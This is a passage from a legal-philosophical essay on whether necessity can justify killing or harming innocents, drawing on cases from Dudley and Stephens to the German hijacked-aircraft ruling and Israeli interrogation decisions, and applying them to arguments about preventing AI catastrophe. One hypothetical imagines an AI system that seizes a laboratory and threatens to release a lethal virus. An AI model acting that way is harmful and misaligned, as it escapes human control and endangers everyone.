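So *Holmes* does not quite support the view that necessity *never* justifies killing an innocent person. Baldwin would apparently have allowed a killing after a fair draw among equals. Coleridge thought that "somewhat strange" and would have convicted Dudley and Stephens even if Parker had lost a lottery. Coleridge's rule is easier to apply and harder to abuse, but Baldwin's is more informative about AI because applying it means asking what the person causing the harm owes the person who suffers it. An AI company's users look more like passengers than like strangers fighting over a plank, because they pay, cannot inspect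 the machinery, and rely on the company to look after them.

### Duress, and statutes that exclude homicide

A century after the *Mignonette*, the House of Lords, then the highest British court, held in *R v Howe* (1987) that people who kill, or help to kill, because someone threatened them cannot use duress as a defense to murder. The judges overruled a 1975 decision that had allowed the defense for people who only assisted. Lord Hailsham saw no relevant difference between duress and necessity here, since a threat is just one source of pressure among others.

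Hailsham reasoned that one innocent life is "at least as valuable" as the defendant's own, or that of someone he loves, so a person who kills under threat cannot claim to have chosen the lesser evil. This argument works well when the choice is one life for another, but not when a gunman threatens to shoot ten hostages unless the defendant shoots one, because ten deaths are worse than one. Lord Mackay's reason also covers that case. He thought it repugnant for the law to give anyone the right to choose that one innocent person should die instead of another.

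*Howe* has had persistent critics, including the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. According to its *Call for Evidence Homicide law* (2025), the Commission recommended in 2006 that duress should be a full defense to murder. It argued that the law should not stigmatize someone who killed in genuine fear of death or serious injury if an ordinary person of reasonable fortitude might have done the same. That argument supports an excuse rather than a justification. The current law is also rather odd in that duress is a defense to conspiracy to murder but not to attempted murder.

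The government did not adopt the 2006 proposals, and *Howe* remains the law. According to the Law Commission's *Law of homicide* (2026), a new consultation on defenses is due in summer 2027 and a final report in 2028.

Some American legislatures have written the traditional rule, or part of it, into statute. Kentucky's choice-of-evils statute, in force since 1975, borrows much of its wording from the Model Penal Code but adds that "no justification can exist under this section for an intentional homicide." The size of the harm avoided makes no difference. But if a court took "intentional" to mean that the defendant was aiming to cause a death, the dam operator could still plead necessity, because she was aiming to save the town and would have been glad if the farmer had escaped.

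Wisconsin takes a middle course. Its necessity statute, as published by the Wisconsin Legislature, covers someone who reasonably believes that an act is the only way to prevent "imminent public disaster," death or great bodily harm. Necessity is a complete defense to other crimes, but it only reduces first-degree intentional homicide to second-degree. If a Wisconsin court treated the dam operator's act as intentional homicide, she could still be guilty of a serious crime even though nothing else would have saved the hundred people. Wisconsin also keeps the old requirement that the pressure come from "natural physical forces," such as a flood. On any ordinary reading, this excludes AI systems, so a defendant who broke the law to stop one could not use this section at all.

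### Why a life is not a resource for others

Philosophers who defend the traditional rule usually argue that a person's life is their own, so other people may not take it to meet their needs, however great. This explains better than counting lives does why it is wrong to kill a healthy person for organs that would save eight patients. The organs belong to the healthy person no matter how many patients need them.

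Baron Huddleston made a similar point to the grand jury that indicted Dudley and Stephens. The lifeboat could hold all four of them, and the danger came from "not the presence of Parker, but the absence of food or drink." Dudley and Stephens killed him because they could eat him. The philosopher Warren Quinn (1989) distinguished between harming people because they are in the way and harming them because they are useful, and argued that the second is harder to justify. Parker was useful, while Frank Askin was in the way, since the danger to the longboat came partly from his weight. The farmer below the dam was neither, since the town would have been just as safe if he had been away.

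Immanuel Kant discussed the plank in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). In his version, one shipwrecked man is already on it, and another, in equal danger, pushes him off. Kant thought that no criminal law could sensibly threaten the second man with execution, because he would fear certain, immediate drowning more than a possible execution later. Kant still considered the act wrong. He thought necessity made it unpunishable but did not give the man a right to the plank.

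Hawaii's commentary used the same fact about deterrence to argue for a necessity defense to homicide. Kant handles it better because he separates what a threat can achieve from what a person may do. His view also fits the outcome for Dudley and Stephens, who were punished mildly but still convicted of murder. His reasoning would not have spared them that conviction, and it would not help someone whom the threat of punishment could deter.

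Among lawyers, Lyons offers the most developed recent defense of the rule, though he accepts more killing than the traditional courts did. He relies on the principle of double effect, from Catholic moral theology, which distinguishes intended harm from harm that is foreseen but not intended. Roughly, an act with a terrible side effect can be permissible if the act is not wrong in itself, the harm is neither the goal nor the means to it, and the reason for acting is serious enough. On this view the dam operator probably does nothing wrong, but Dudley was wrong to kill Parker for food and would have been even if it had saved a thousand people. Lyons holds that intentionally taking an innocent life can never be justified and that no legal defense should suggest otherwise.

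The weak point is the distinction between intending a death and merely foreseeing it. Holmes could have said that he only wanted Askin out of the boat and would have been glad if Askin had survived. If that makes the death unintended, the principle permits almost anything that a defendant can describe cleverly. If it does not, the principle's defenders must explain which effects are so closely tied to an act that anyone who intends the act also intends them. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness and have not agreed on a solution.

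This view is harder to defend in extreme cases. If killing one innocent person were certain to prevent human extinction, many philosophers who reject the Code's arithmetic would still permit the killing, because they think the prohibition gives way above some threshold. Robert Nozick, who argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that individual rights limit what others may do for the general good, left open whether those limits may be broken to avoid "catastrophic moral horror." A threshold is hard to set without being arbitrary, but having none would mean letting everyone die in this case, including the person whose rights are at stake.

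The threshold view seems more plausible than the absolute one, but it gives much less support to actual killings than it appears to. The example is persuasive because it assumes certainty. Someone deciding whether to kill an AI researcher, for example, could not know that the death would prevent extinction. It might even make things worse by provoking a crackdown on safety advocates or moving the work somewhere less careful. A person who believes in a threshold can therefore consistently treat the prohibition as absolute in practice.

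### Surveys of sacrificial dilemmas

In *Universals and Variations in Moral Decisions Made in 42 Countries by 70,000 Participants* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues tested how widely people share these judgments. They presented three versions of the trolley problem online in ten languages. In each version, one death saves five people. The first is the ordinary side-track case. In the second, the side track loops back toward the five, who survive only because the one person's body stops the trolley. In the third, the bystander pushes someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path.

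About four in five participants approved of the sacrifice in the first version, about seven in ten in the second, and about half in the third. Approval varied widely between countries, but the order was the same in all 42. People seem to care about how a death happens as well as how many people die, and they object most when someone lays hands on the victim and uses his body to stop the danger.

Professional philosophers lean more clearly against the footbridge killing. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey, 56 percent opposed pushing the man and 22 percent favored it, while 63 percent favored diverting the trolley and 13 percent opposed it.

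These results give little support to either side of the legal argument. The Code's simple comparison of harms would give the same answer in all three trolley cases, but people judge the cases differently. Awad's participants also split about evenly on the footbridge case, which would not have happened if most people accepted an absolute ban on using a person to save others.

The surveys also cannot show what the law should be. Participants chose to visit the website, so they were not a representative sample of their countries. More importantly, the questions stipulated that the sacrifice would work and that nothing else would. In court, a defendant who claims this may be mistaken, frightened or lying. Someone can approve of diverting a trolley and still want the law to forbid killing, because they do not trust other people to judge correctly when a sacrifice is necessary. Because the questions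 guarantee the facts, they do not address Coleridge's worries about self-interest and false pleas.

### What the rule covers in the case of AI

The rule directly forbids making an AI catastrophe less likely by intentionally killing someone who is not attacking anyone. It forbids an activist from murdering an engineer to delay a project. Even if the engineer is a threat to everybody, doing lawful work at a desk is not the kind of unlawful attack that self-defense requires. The rule equally forbids a company or a government from having people killed to keep a dangerous system secret. In each case, the killing is wrong even if the catastrophe would be far worse, because the rule excludes that comparison.

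Most present AI harms are not like this. Many are not lethal, such as when someone loses money or an AI agent breaks into a company's computers. The traditional rule does not protect people from such harms, and the law that contains it generally allows necessity to justify them sometimes. Kentucky's statute excludes intentional homicide from the defense but allows other offenses that prevent a greater and imminent injury. Arizona also excludes offenses involving serious physical injury, but a break-in could still qualify. A critic who cites *Dudley and Stephens* against a developer whose product leaked private data can use Coleridge's point about people who profit from the necessity they claim, but the conviction is not a precedent for that case.

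Other harms are lethal but unintended. Suppose a company releases a medical chatbot to 100 million people and expects its mistakes to kill about ten of them, a risk of one in ten million for each user. The company does not want anyone to die and does not know who will. On Lyons's view this is not intentional killing, so it could be permissible if the reason for releasing the chatbot is serious enough. If the rule were extended to forbid every such risk, it would also forbid bridges and vaccines, since people who build or supply enough of them can expect a few deaths.

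Much then depends on whether the plan needs the deaths. If the company releases the chatbot to fund safety research, the plan would go better if nobody were hurt, so the victims are in the farmer's position. But some people who worry about AI have speculated that governments might not act without a "warning shot," a serious accident short of catastrophe. Somebody who deliberately let an accident happen for that reason would need people to be hurt, because the injuries would frighten the government into acting. Those victims would be in Parker's position, and if they died, the traditional rule would condemn the plan even though nobody had picked them out by name.

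The claim that developers learn to control AI by releasing flawed systems falls between the two. The injuries are side effects if engineers learn from watching ordinary use, but if they learn mainly from studying the injuries, they benefit from people who did not agree to provide that benefit. Benefiting from the injuries is still different from wanting them, and a developer who would gladly have learned the same lesson in a laboratory is not in Dudley's position. But if the laboratory was available and the developer did not use it, the injured users have a complaint much like that of Askin, who asked only that the crew wait until morning and give him the same chance as everyone else.

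## The view that killing can be justified when the victim would die anyway

Some judges and legal scholars think a killing can be lawful if the victim would have died in the same disaster as everyone else. *Necessity and Murder* (Tamblyn, 2015) turns this idea into a precise defense. The farmer below the dam was not such a victim, because the farmer would have lived if the operator had kept the gate shut. The cabin boy Richard Parker came close to being one, since he was likely to die before the men who ate him, but the judges still called his killing murder.

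The idea matters for AI because human extinction would kill everyone, including those who might otherwise die in the effort to prevent it. If extinction were otherwise certain, a defender of present AI harms could argue that the victims would soon have died anyway.

### The conjoined twins

In August 2000 a Manchester hospital asked a court for permission to separate newborn twins, known in the case as Jodie and Mary, who were joined at the pelvis. Each had her own brain, heart and lungs, but Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive. She lived on blood that Jodie's heart pumped to her through a shared artery. The strain would eventually make Jodie's heart fail, and doctors expected both girls to die within three to six months, or perhaps a little later. If surgeons cut the artery, Jodie could expect a fairly normal life and Mary would die within minutes. The parents, devout Roman Catholics,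 would not agree to kill one daughter to save the other.

In *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2001), the Court of Appeal allowed an operation to separate conjoined twins. The first judge had allowed it by comparing it to withdrawing treatment from a patient. The three appeal judges rejected that comparison because cutting an artery is a positive act, but they each allowed the operation for different reasons.

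Lord Justice Ward relied on a conflict between the doctors' duties to protect each girl's life. They would fail Mary if they operated and Jodie if they did not, and Ward thought the law had to let them choose the lesser evil. He insisted that the girls' lives had equal worth, but preferred Jodie because only her body could make use of the chance to live. He also compared the operation to defending someone from an attack. A six-year-old boy shooting people in a school playground would be too young to commit a crime, but the law would still let someone kill him to save the others. Mary was equally blameless, but she was killing Jodie by drawing on her blood.

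Lord Justice Robert Walker thought the operation was in both girls' interests. He reasoned that Mary's death would be a foreseen result of the surgery, not its purpose, and that separation would give her, "even in death," a whole body of her own. It is hard to see how this could benefit a girl who would die within minutes, and Ward dismissed it as an illusory goal. Walker was more persuasive when he said he would, if necessary, extend the necessity defense to doctors whose legal duties conflict and whose patient is bound to die soon anyway.

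Lord Justice Brooke was the only one to rest his decision mainly on necessity. He took three requirements from Sir James Stephen, a Victorian judge who wrote a digest of the criminal law:

1. The act is needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil.
2. The person does no more than is reasonably necessary for that purpose.
3. The evil inflicted is not disproportionate to the evil avoided.

Brooke then explained why *Dudley and Stephens* did not settle the matter. Lord Coleridge had asked who could judge such a necessity, and how anyone could compare the value of lives. Brooke replied that Mary was "self-designated for a very early death," so nobody had to select her, and that doctors in such cases could almost always put the facts to a court before operating. He also held that necessity does not require an emergency in the ordinary sense, which mattered because the twins had months to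 live. The hospital had a much stronger claim to necessity than Dudley, since its doctors were not saving themselves and they asked a judge first.

To prevent the decision from being read too broadly, Ward said it applied only if nobody could save one person without causing a second person's death, the second person's continued existence would inevitably kill the first within a short time, and only the first could ever live independently. He denied that a doctor may kill a patient just because the patient cannot survive. Mary's short life expectancy therefore did not justify the operation by itself. It mattered because she was also endangering Jodie, through no fault of her own.

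### The man on the ladder

Brooke also discussed the Zeebrugge ferry disaster of 1987. An army corporal told the inquest that he and dozens of others had been in the water near the foot of a rope ladder, in danger of drowning. A young man on the ladder, petrified by cold or fear, had not moved up or down for at least ten minutes. The corporal finally told people to push him off. Nobody saw the young man again, and the corporal and many others climbed to safety. According to Tamblyn, no prosecution followed.

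The law professor John Smith, whose lecture Brooke cited, thought a judge could easily distinguish this case from *Dudley and Stephens*. Nobody had to choose a victim, because only one person was blocking the ladder. Unlike Parker, the young man was also keeping the others from a place where they had a right and an urgent need to go.

Both are good reasons, but they would apply just as well if the young man could have held on until a rescuer reached him. The case is therefore weaker support for killing people who would die anyway than it first appears.

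### A defense for people who face death together

Tamblyn's defense would apply when two or more people are virtually certain to die soon, together and from the same cause, and the only way to save any of them is to kill a particular member of the group. The killer need not belong to the group. Tamblyn's justification is that saving some of the group is better than losing everyone. No court has adopted the defense, though he argues that it fits the outcomes of the leading English cases.

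Tamblyn uses the requirement of a particular victim to explain the conviction of Dudley and Stephens. The men could have survived by eating any one of the four, and he does not want the law to protect whoever is "strongest or sneakiest." The requirement of a single cause rules out killing someone who is dying from one cause to save people threatened by another. A surgeon could not kill a man with a day left to live and give his organs to the victims of a car crash, because the man and the crash victims are not, in Tamblyn's phrase, "in the same boat."

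Tamblyn's defense is much narrower than the Model Penal Code's comparison of evils. It would not help the dam operator, because the farmer was safe until she opened the gate and moved the danger from the town to him. Tamblyn objects to duress as a defense to murder for the same reason, since a man who kills a stranger because a gunman threatens to kill him otherwise has moved the danger from himself to the stranger.

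Tamblyn also wants to spare courts from judging public policy. Under Tamblyn's test, a court would decide only who was about to die and what could have saved them. In *Monsanto v Tilly*, an English case from the 1990s, protesters who had pulled up genetically modified crops said they were protecting the public. The judges replied that they had neither the means nor the constitutional role to decide whether the technology did more good than harm, and that this was a matter for the legislature. A court would face similar difficulties if a developer argued that the injuries its AI system caused were worthwhile because they made the world safer.

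The test is less neutral than Tamblyn suggests. Mary's failing organs are why separation would kill her and not Jodie, yet he says they are irrelevant because both twins faced death from being joined. The "particular person" will often be the sickest or the worst placed, so the defense may protect the strong more than he intends.

Another of Tamblyn's examples shows how hard it is to know that someone is doomed. A mountaineer had gone over a precipice and was threatening to drag down the man roped to him, who cut the rope. Tamblyn treats the fallen climber as someone who was going to die anyway, but acknowledges in a footnote that he survived. The climber, Joe Simpson, wrote *Touching the Void* about it. Cutting the rope may still have been the right decision, even though the prediction that Simpson would die anyway was wrong.

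Tamblyn thinks his defense would "surely" make it lawful to shoot down a hijacked airliner in an attack like that of September 11, 2001. The passengers would die in the crash anyway, and shooting down the plane would save the people in the building. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had already struck down a law that allowed this.

### The German decision on hijacked aircraft

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small plane, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless he was allowed a telephone call to the United States. The police evacuated the city center. The hijacker turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed once the authorities met his demands. Partly because of this incident, the German parliament passed a law that let the defense minister order the air force to shoot down a plane, but only if the circumstances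 indicated that someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could prevent this.

Six people who often flew challenged the law. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared it void, partly because the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons in this way inside Germany. The court also held that parliament could not authorize killing innocent passengers and crew at all.

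The court's main reason was human dignity, which the German constitution protects absolutely. The state may not treat a person as a mere object. Passengers and crew on a hijacked plane cannot escape or influence what happens to them, and the hijackers are already treating them as objects. The court held that a government that shot down the plane would also treat them as objects, by killing them as a means of saving others. It saw no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane that carried only attackers, because they chose to attack and can stop at any time.

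The government's supporters had argued that the passengers were "doomed anyway." The court answered that people's lives and dignity have the same protection however long they have left to live. This is hard to deny as a general principle, since it is still murder to kill a patient who has terminal cancer. The court called the suggestion that passengers accept the risk when they board "an entirely preposterous fiction," and it also rejected the suggestion that hostages become part of the weapon.

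The judges also doubted that anyone could know the passengers were doomed. Associations representing pilots and cabin crew told the court that fighter pilots can see little of what happens inside another plane, even in good weather. Messages have to pass from the cabin to the cockpit and then to the ground, and the situation may change within seconds, so the minister would usually be acting on suspicion. The people on board might also make the shooting unnecessary, as passengers may have done on the fourth plane on September 11, which crashed in Pennsylvania before reaching any target.

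The Federal Constitutional Court did not decide whether someone who shot down a plane anyway would be guilty of a crime. It also left open whether people can have a duty to give up their lives when this is the only way to protect the community from an attack meant to destroy it. The court did not need to answer that second question because a hijacking, unlike extinction, does not threaten a whole society.

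### Objections to the German decision

Müller, in *Identifying German Legal Approaches to Terror* (2018), argues that the passengers' deaths are a side effect of the rescue and not a means to it, since shooting down the plane would work equally well without them aboard. In this respect they resemble the farmer below the dam more than Parker. Müller adds that the court's reasoning would forbid any military operation that kills civilians, although German law accepts some of these deaths in war. The people on the ground are innocent too, and might say that a state that did nothing had given up their lives.

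Müller is right that the court misdescribed the deaths as a means. But he agrees with the court that a life with little time left counts fully. If it counted for less, a hospital could send terminally ill patients home to make room for people with better prospects. He would allow shooting down a plane only when the crash is absolutely certain, which might not be until a few seconds before impact, when a large airliner can no longer turn away. At that point he would compare the expected number of survivors. He admits that a law with this condition would seldom be useful.

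Other critics would give the state more freedom. Hörnle (2007), in *Hijacked Airplanes*, concludes that a private person who shot down the plane would do wrong but should be excused. State officials have to protect both groups, and in her view they may save the greater number. *Book Review*, a response to another commentator on the case, warns that the decision gives attackers a reason to choose planes with innocent people aboard, because the state cannot lawfully shoot them down.

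Lepsius, in *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft* (2006), thinks the court decided more than it had to. It could have ruled only on the limits on the armed forces, and by going further it denied parliament the right to make "tragic choices." He finds the evidence about uncertainty more persuasive. Planes often lose radio contact for harmless reasons, and it is almost impossible to see into a cockpit from another aircraft. In his view, parliament had legislated for a situation that would never happen.

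In 2007 the defense minister, Franz Josef Jung, said that he would give the order in an emergency despite the decision. He would have had no legal authority to do so, and a criminal court might have had to decide whether to punish him.

The critics' objections are stronger against the argument from dignity than against the argument from uncertainty. Even Müller, who rejects most of the court's reasoning about dignity, would require the government to wait until it was sure. Uncertainty is also a problem for anyone who wants to apply the "doomed anyway" argument to AI, where there is far less evidence than a radar track provides.

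### What would have to be true of an AI catastrophe

Suppose an AI system has taken over a laboratory and within a week will release a virus that will kill everyone on Earth. Engineers can stop it only by cutting the power to one district, where a patient depends on a ventilator that nobody can replace in time. She will die today if they cut the power, but otherwise the virus will soon kill her along with everyone else.

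This case meets all of Tamblyn's conditions. The patient is virtually certain to die soon, from the same cause as everyone else, and the only act that can save anyone will kill her in particular, a few days before she would otherwise die. Even someone who thinks the German court was right about airliners would find it very hard to tell the engineers to leave the power on.

Present decisions about AI are different, mainly because nobody is virtually certain to die in a catastrophe, even if the expected number of deaths is large. Toby Ord estimates a one in ten chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe in the next century. Even on that estimate, a 30-year-old who dies this year because of a faulty AI system has probably lost decades of life.

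The catastrophe must also be close. Everyone dies eventually, so the fact that a victim would have died anyway means little unless the death was near. Tamblyn would relax the imminence requirement if people had to act now or lose their only chance to save anyone, as with the twins. That is sensible, but it does not reduce the victim's loss. If extinction were certain in thirty years, killing a healthy young person today to prevent it would still deprive that person of thirty years of life.

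Extinction fits the requirement of a common cause very well, since everyone would die from the same cause. Other catastrophes fit it badly. If an AI disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, a person who died to prevent it would probably have survived it. A permanent loss of human control might not kill anyone. The argument therefore cannot cover everything people mean by an AI catastrophe.

A company that releases a flawed system also does not usually need any particular person to die, and it can often change who bears the risk. Tamblyn mentions a bolder version of his defense that would not require a particular victim, but it would apply only as a last resort, when there is no fair way to choose the victim, such as by consent. Ward's conditions are even harder to meet, because a chatbot's users do not endanger anyone by staying alive. Brooke's requirements are closer to being met. Extinction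 is irreparable, and one death is not disproportionate to it, but nobody has yet shown that extinction is inevitable.

The argument works better for smaller harms. If extinction were otherwise certain, a woman who lost her savings in a successful effort to prevent it would be far better off than if nobody had acted. This becomes doubtful when extinction is less certain. If the effort lowered the risk from 10 percent to 9.9 percent, she would have lost her savings, without her consent, for a one in a thousand improvement in her chance of survival. Many people would accept that trade, but others might not.

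A developer could make a better argument about risks that are spread over many people. The medical chatbot described earlier exposed each user to a one in ten million chance of death. If releasing it lowered everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe by one in a million, each user would be safer overall. This argument does not assume that anyone would die anyway, but it does require good evidence that the release makes a catastrophe less likely, which many critics of AI companies deny. It also does not support harming someone whose own overall risk goes up.

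The question that the German court left open also gives little support to a defender of AI harms. The court did not say whether people have a duty to sacrifice themselves when a deliberate attack threatens their whole society. A defender could argue that extinction also threatens a whole society, but would still have to show that the duty exists and that it covers an accident no one intended.

The engineers' case changes if they are less sure of the danger, for example if they think there is only a one in ten chance that the system can release the virus. The patient might then have recovered and lived for years, so they can no longer say that she would have died anyway. They may still believe that they should cut the power, but they would have to argue that the risk to everyone else outweighs her life. Tamblyn designed his defense to avoid this general comparison of evils.

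## The view that necessity covers emergencies and cannot authorize a policy

Some judges and legal scholars accept that a person who breaks the law in an emergency may plead necessity afterward, but deny that anyone can use the defense as permission to plan such acts or to write rules for them. On this view, the engineers who cut the power to one district may plead necessity for that decision, but their company cannot rely on the defense to add a page to its staff manual telling employees to black out the district whenever an AI system looks dangerous.

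If the dam operator floods the farm once to save the town from the rising river, a court can examine what she knew that night and what else she could have done. If the river rises every spring and a manual tells her to flood the farm each time, the dam's owners have had a year to build a spillway, buy the farm or ask the legislature for a floodgate law. The town is in as much danger as before, but the owners can no longer say they were taken by surprise.

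This view is a bigger obstacle to the argument about AI than the traditional ban on killing, because it applies to harms of every size.

### Perka and the lost climber

In *Perka v. The Queen* (1984), the Supreme Court of Canada treated necessity as an excuse for people who have no realistic choice. According to Quimbee's summary of the case for law students, the defendants were carrying marijuana by boat from Colombia to Alaska when mechanical trouble and dangerous weather drove them to the Canadian coast for repairs. The ship ran aground, the crew unloaded the marijuana, and the police arrested them for bringing it into Canada, which they said they had never meant to do.

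Justice Brian Dickson, writing for the majority, explained the defense with the example of a lost climber who is about to freeze to death and breaks into a mountain cabin. Galloway quotes the passage in *Necessity as a Justification*. The climber is physically able to stay outside, but Dickson thought he had no true choice, because "normal human instincts" compel him to go in. Breaking in is still wrong, but the law excuses him because people can't be expected to freeze to death rather than break into a cabin.

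Dickson refused to treat necessity as a justification because judges would then have to second-guess the legislature. He wrote that no legal system could entitle people to break the law because they thought it conflicted with "some higher social value." The usual argument about AI appeals to such a value, the prevention of human extinction, so on Dickson's account it cannot support a necessity plea.

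This kind of excuse also cannot cover a plan made in advance. A climber who packs a crowbar in the morning, planning to break into the cabin if the afternoon turns cold, has made his choice before any emergency. A mountain guide cannot tell clients to do the same, because the excuse covers only the person whose instincts took over. Dickson also doubted that people face a real emergency if they should have foreseen that their own conduct would probably lead to one. A developer that expects its systems to hurt people, and decides in advance how many injuries it will accept, has also made its choice before any emergency.

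Galloway thinks Dickson relied far too much on instinct. A second climber might be safe but break into the cabin to fetch help for a stranger. Dickson wanted the defense to cover such people too, so he would have to say that instinct compelled the rescue, which would make it odd to praise the rescuer. Galloway also finds it strange to require that an act be both the only realistic option and the better of two options. In a separate opinion, Justice Bertha Wilson left room for treating some necessary acts as rightful. Berger argues in *A Choice Among Values* that Canadian law should accept necessity as a justification when someone pursues a value greater than obedience to the law.

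Galloway is surely right about the second climber. People who act calmly for others can have a good claim to necessity, as the surgeons who separated the conjoined twins did. But if necessity can make an act right, overwhelmed instincts don't explain why nobody may plan such acts. The Supreme Court of Israel gave a different reason in 1999, without deciding whether necessity is a justification or an excuse.

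### The Israeli decision of 1999

For years Israel's domestic security service, Shin Bet, had used the necessity defense as the basis for written interrogation rules. A commission of inquiry under Moshe Landau, a former president of the Supreme Court, reported on the agency's methods in 1987. A committee of ministers relied on the commission's recommendations and the necessity defense to approve a procedure that let interrogators use physical means when they thought a particular case justified it. Justice Elron (2018) described this history in a later judgment.

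The methods included violent shaking and the "Shabach" position, in which a suspect sat for hours on a low, tilted chair with his hands tied behind him and a sack over his head while loud music played. Human rights groups and former detainees asked the court to stop the use of these methods. According to the English translation of the judgment, in Versa's *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel*, no statute authorized them, but the government argued that an interrogator who uses them to find a ticking bomb chooses the lesser evil and commits no crime. It also argued that society should want him to do this, and that his superiors may therefore tell him beforehand when the conditions for necessity exist.

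The last step, from saying that an act is right to telling people to do it, seems natural. Aharon Barak, the court's president, accepted much of the argument leading up to it. He was willing to assume that an interrogator on trial could plead necessity in a ticking-bomb case, even if the bomb was set to explode in several weeks, provided that the explosion was certain and nothing else could prevent it. On this reading, the need to act had to be immediate, even if the explosion was not.

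Barak still held that necessity "cannot constitute the basis for rules regarding an interrogation." He described the defense as covering "an improvised reaction to an unpredictable event." He quoted two scholars, Mordechai Kremnitzer and Re'em Segev, who explained that the defense exists because nobody can write accurate rules in advance for every emergency. That reason disappears when a situation is familiar and likely to recur, because officials can then think it through and write rules that apply to everyone equally.

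Barak also separated liability from authority. A court can decline to punish an interrogator without finding that he had the power to act as he did. For example, a driver with a dying passenger may escape conviction for speeding, but a hospital could not rely on that to tell its staff to ignore speed limits. Ambulance crews can speed because traffic laws give them an exemption, usually with conditions about sirens and care for other drivers. Barak held that the state needs a statute before it may infringe anyone's rights. He also held that Israel's parliament had not considered interrogation when it enacted the necessity defense, so a government that wanted these powers had to ask parliament for them.

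This part of the decision is narrow. Barak did not say whether parliament should grant the powers, though he noted that any such law would have to respect the country's basic law on human dignity. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court later went further in a case about hijacked planes, holding that even parliament could not authorize killing innocent passengers. There is also some tension within the Israeli judgment, because Barak called the ban on torture absolute, with "no room for balancing," but left interrogators the necessity defense, which consists largely of balancing one harm against another.

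Justice Yaakov Kedmi agreed that the existing rules were illegal but did not want to leave the state helpless in a ticking-bomb case. He proposed suspending the judgment for a year, so that interrogators could still use exceptional methods in rare cases with the attorney general's approval. His worry also applies to AI, since a danger may arise before a legislature has dealt with it. Barak answered that an interrogator who acts without authority can still plead necessity. The interrogator then bears the risk of being wrong. That is hard on a junior official, but people who know they may have to defend an act in court have a strong reason to check whether the emergency is real.

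### How the exception acquired a procedure

Barak had added that the attorney general could adopt guidelines on when not to prosecute interrogators who claimed necessity. Attorney General Elyakim Rubinstein issued them within two months. Under the guidelines, each case would be decided separately, based on the danger, the alternatives, the methods and the part superiors played in approving them. Rubinstein also used the guidelines to recommend that Shin Bet write internal rules on consultation and permission.

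The Supreme Court considered how this worked in its December 2017 decision on As'ad Abu Ghosh, whose interrogators suspected in 2007 that he knew of a coming attack. Lawfare's *Back to the 'Ticking Bomb' Doctrine* describes the case. Abu Ghosh said that interrogators had beaten him, tied him in painful positions and threatened his family. The state disputed some of this and denied that its methods amounted to torture. The interrogation led to the discovery of a bomb laboratory on his roof. Sixteen days after the harsh methods, another suspect he had named gave information that led to the discovery of an explosive vest in Tel Aviv. The court held that the necessity defense could never cover torture, but it found no torture and accepted the defense. It did not think that consulting superiors made the interrogators' decision any less urgent or specific to the case.

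Elron's judgment a year later concerned Firas Tbeish, whom interrogators suspected of knowing where a Hamas cell kept its weapons. They questioned him for about a week before using what the state calls "special means," and used them again three days later. He gave information that led to a large number of weapons. Tbeish said his interrogators had beaten and shaken him until he lost consciousness. They denied most of this, and the judges, who saw classified evidence that he could not, found that he had not proved torture.

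Elron held that the cell's intention to use the hidden weapons was enough, even though nobody knew when it might attack. Justice Isaac Amit conceded that this was not a classic ticking bomb, but considered the danger nearly certain. In the 1999 decision, Barak had imagined a bomb that someone had already set. Applying that decision to Tbeish's interrogators, who were looking for guns that someone might use, stretches it a good deal.

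Tbeish also wanted the court to strike down the consultation rules, which he saw as a way of approving torture in advance. Elron replied that Barak had forbidden general instructions, not advice from a superior about one suspect as events unfold. Elron thought consultation could protect suspects, because senior officers have more experience and may face prosecution themselves. Justice David Mintz added that the law requires the act to be immediate but not spontaneous.

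Elron and Mintz have a point, because it would be perverse to allow the defense to an interrogator who panics and deny it to one who stops to ask for advice. The hospital in the twins' case gained credibility by going to a judge first. But an organization writes a consultation procedure only if it expects the same kind of decision to come up again, and Kremnitzer and Segev said that recurring situations need rules made openly and in advance. Kremnitzer also co-wrote a legal opinion that Tbeish's lawyers relied on.

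The *Lawfare* article accepts that consultation is desirable but objects to the combination of arrangements around it. Shin Bet had a procedure for approving special methods, the attorney general had announced when he would not prosecute, and no interrogator had ever stood trial, despite hundreds of complaints. The article concludes that these conditions make the ban on advance authorization "almost meaningless." The lack of prosecutions also weakens Elron's argument that superiors will be careful because they could face charges.

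Later reports support the same conclusion. In the appeal of Amiram Ben-Uliel, an Israeli convicted of murdering members of a Palestinian family, one of the defense lawyers wrote that the operating instructions for the special means fit on one printed page, according to The Jewish Independent (2022). He was arguing for his client, but if he is right, it is hard to call the methods improvised. In November 2025 the UN Committee against Torture objected that Israeli law still lets officials escape liability through necessity and that the special means remain secret, according to Scoop's *UN Committee Against Torture Publishes Findings On Albania, Argentina, Bahrain And Israel*.

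The state replies that interrogators have relied on necessity in only a "tiny percentage" of cases. The Jerusalem Post's *Rights group accuses Shin Bet watchdog of whitewashing torture of Palestinians* (2026) reports some oversight, with the Justice Ministry's inspector demanding changes to procedures or reprimanding interrogators in dozens of cases since 2014. Rare use is good, but a standing procedure is still not an improvised reaction, however rarely interrogators use it.

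An AI company could also let an emergency exception become routine without anyone intending it. Suppose it skips a safety test once because a reckless rival is about to release a dangerous system, and the decision seems defensible. The company then forms a committee to consider similar requests, and the committee creates a form for them. After a few years, staff submit the form with every release and cite an emergency each time.

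### The American memorandum of 2002

Lawyers at the U.S. Justice Department took the opposite view from Barak's. In August 2002 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the rest of the executive branch, sent the White House a memorandum on the federal law against torture. The office argued that necessity or self-defense might justify an interrogator who broke that law to prevent another attack by al-Qaeda.

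The memorandum relied on the Model Penal Code's choice of evils and addressed in a footnote whether Congress had excluded the defense. The international convention against torture states that no exceptional circumstances can justify torture. Congress left that sentence out of the American statute, and the lawyers inferred that it meant to keep the necessity defense available. The inference is weak because Congress made torture a crime to carry out a treaty that allows no exceptions, so the omission is poor evidence that it meant to create one.

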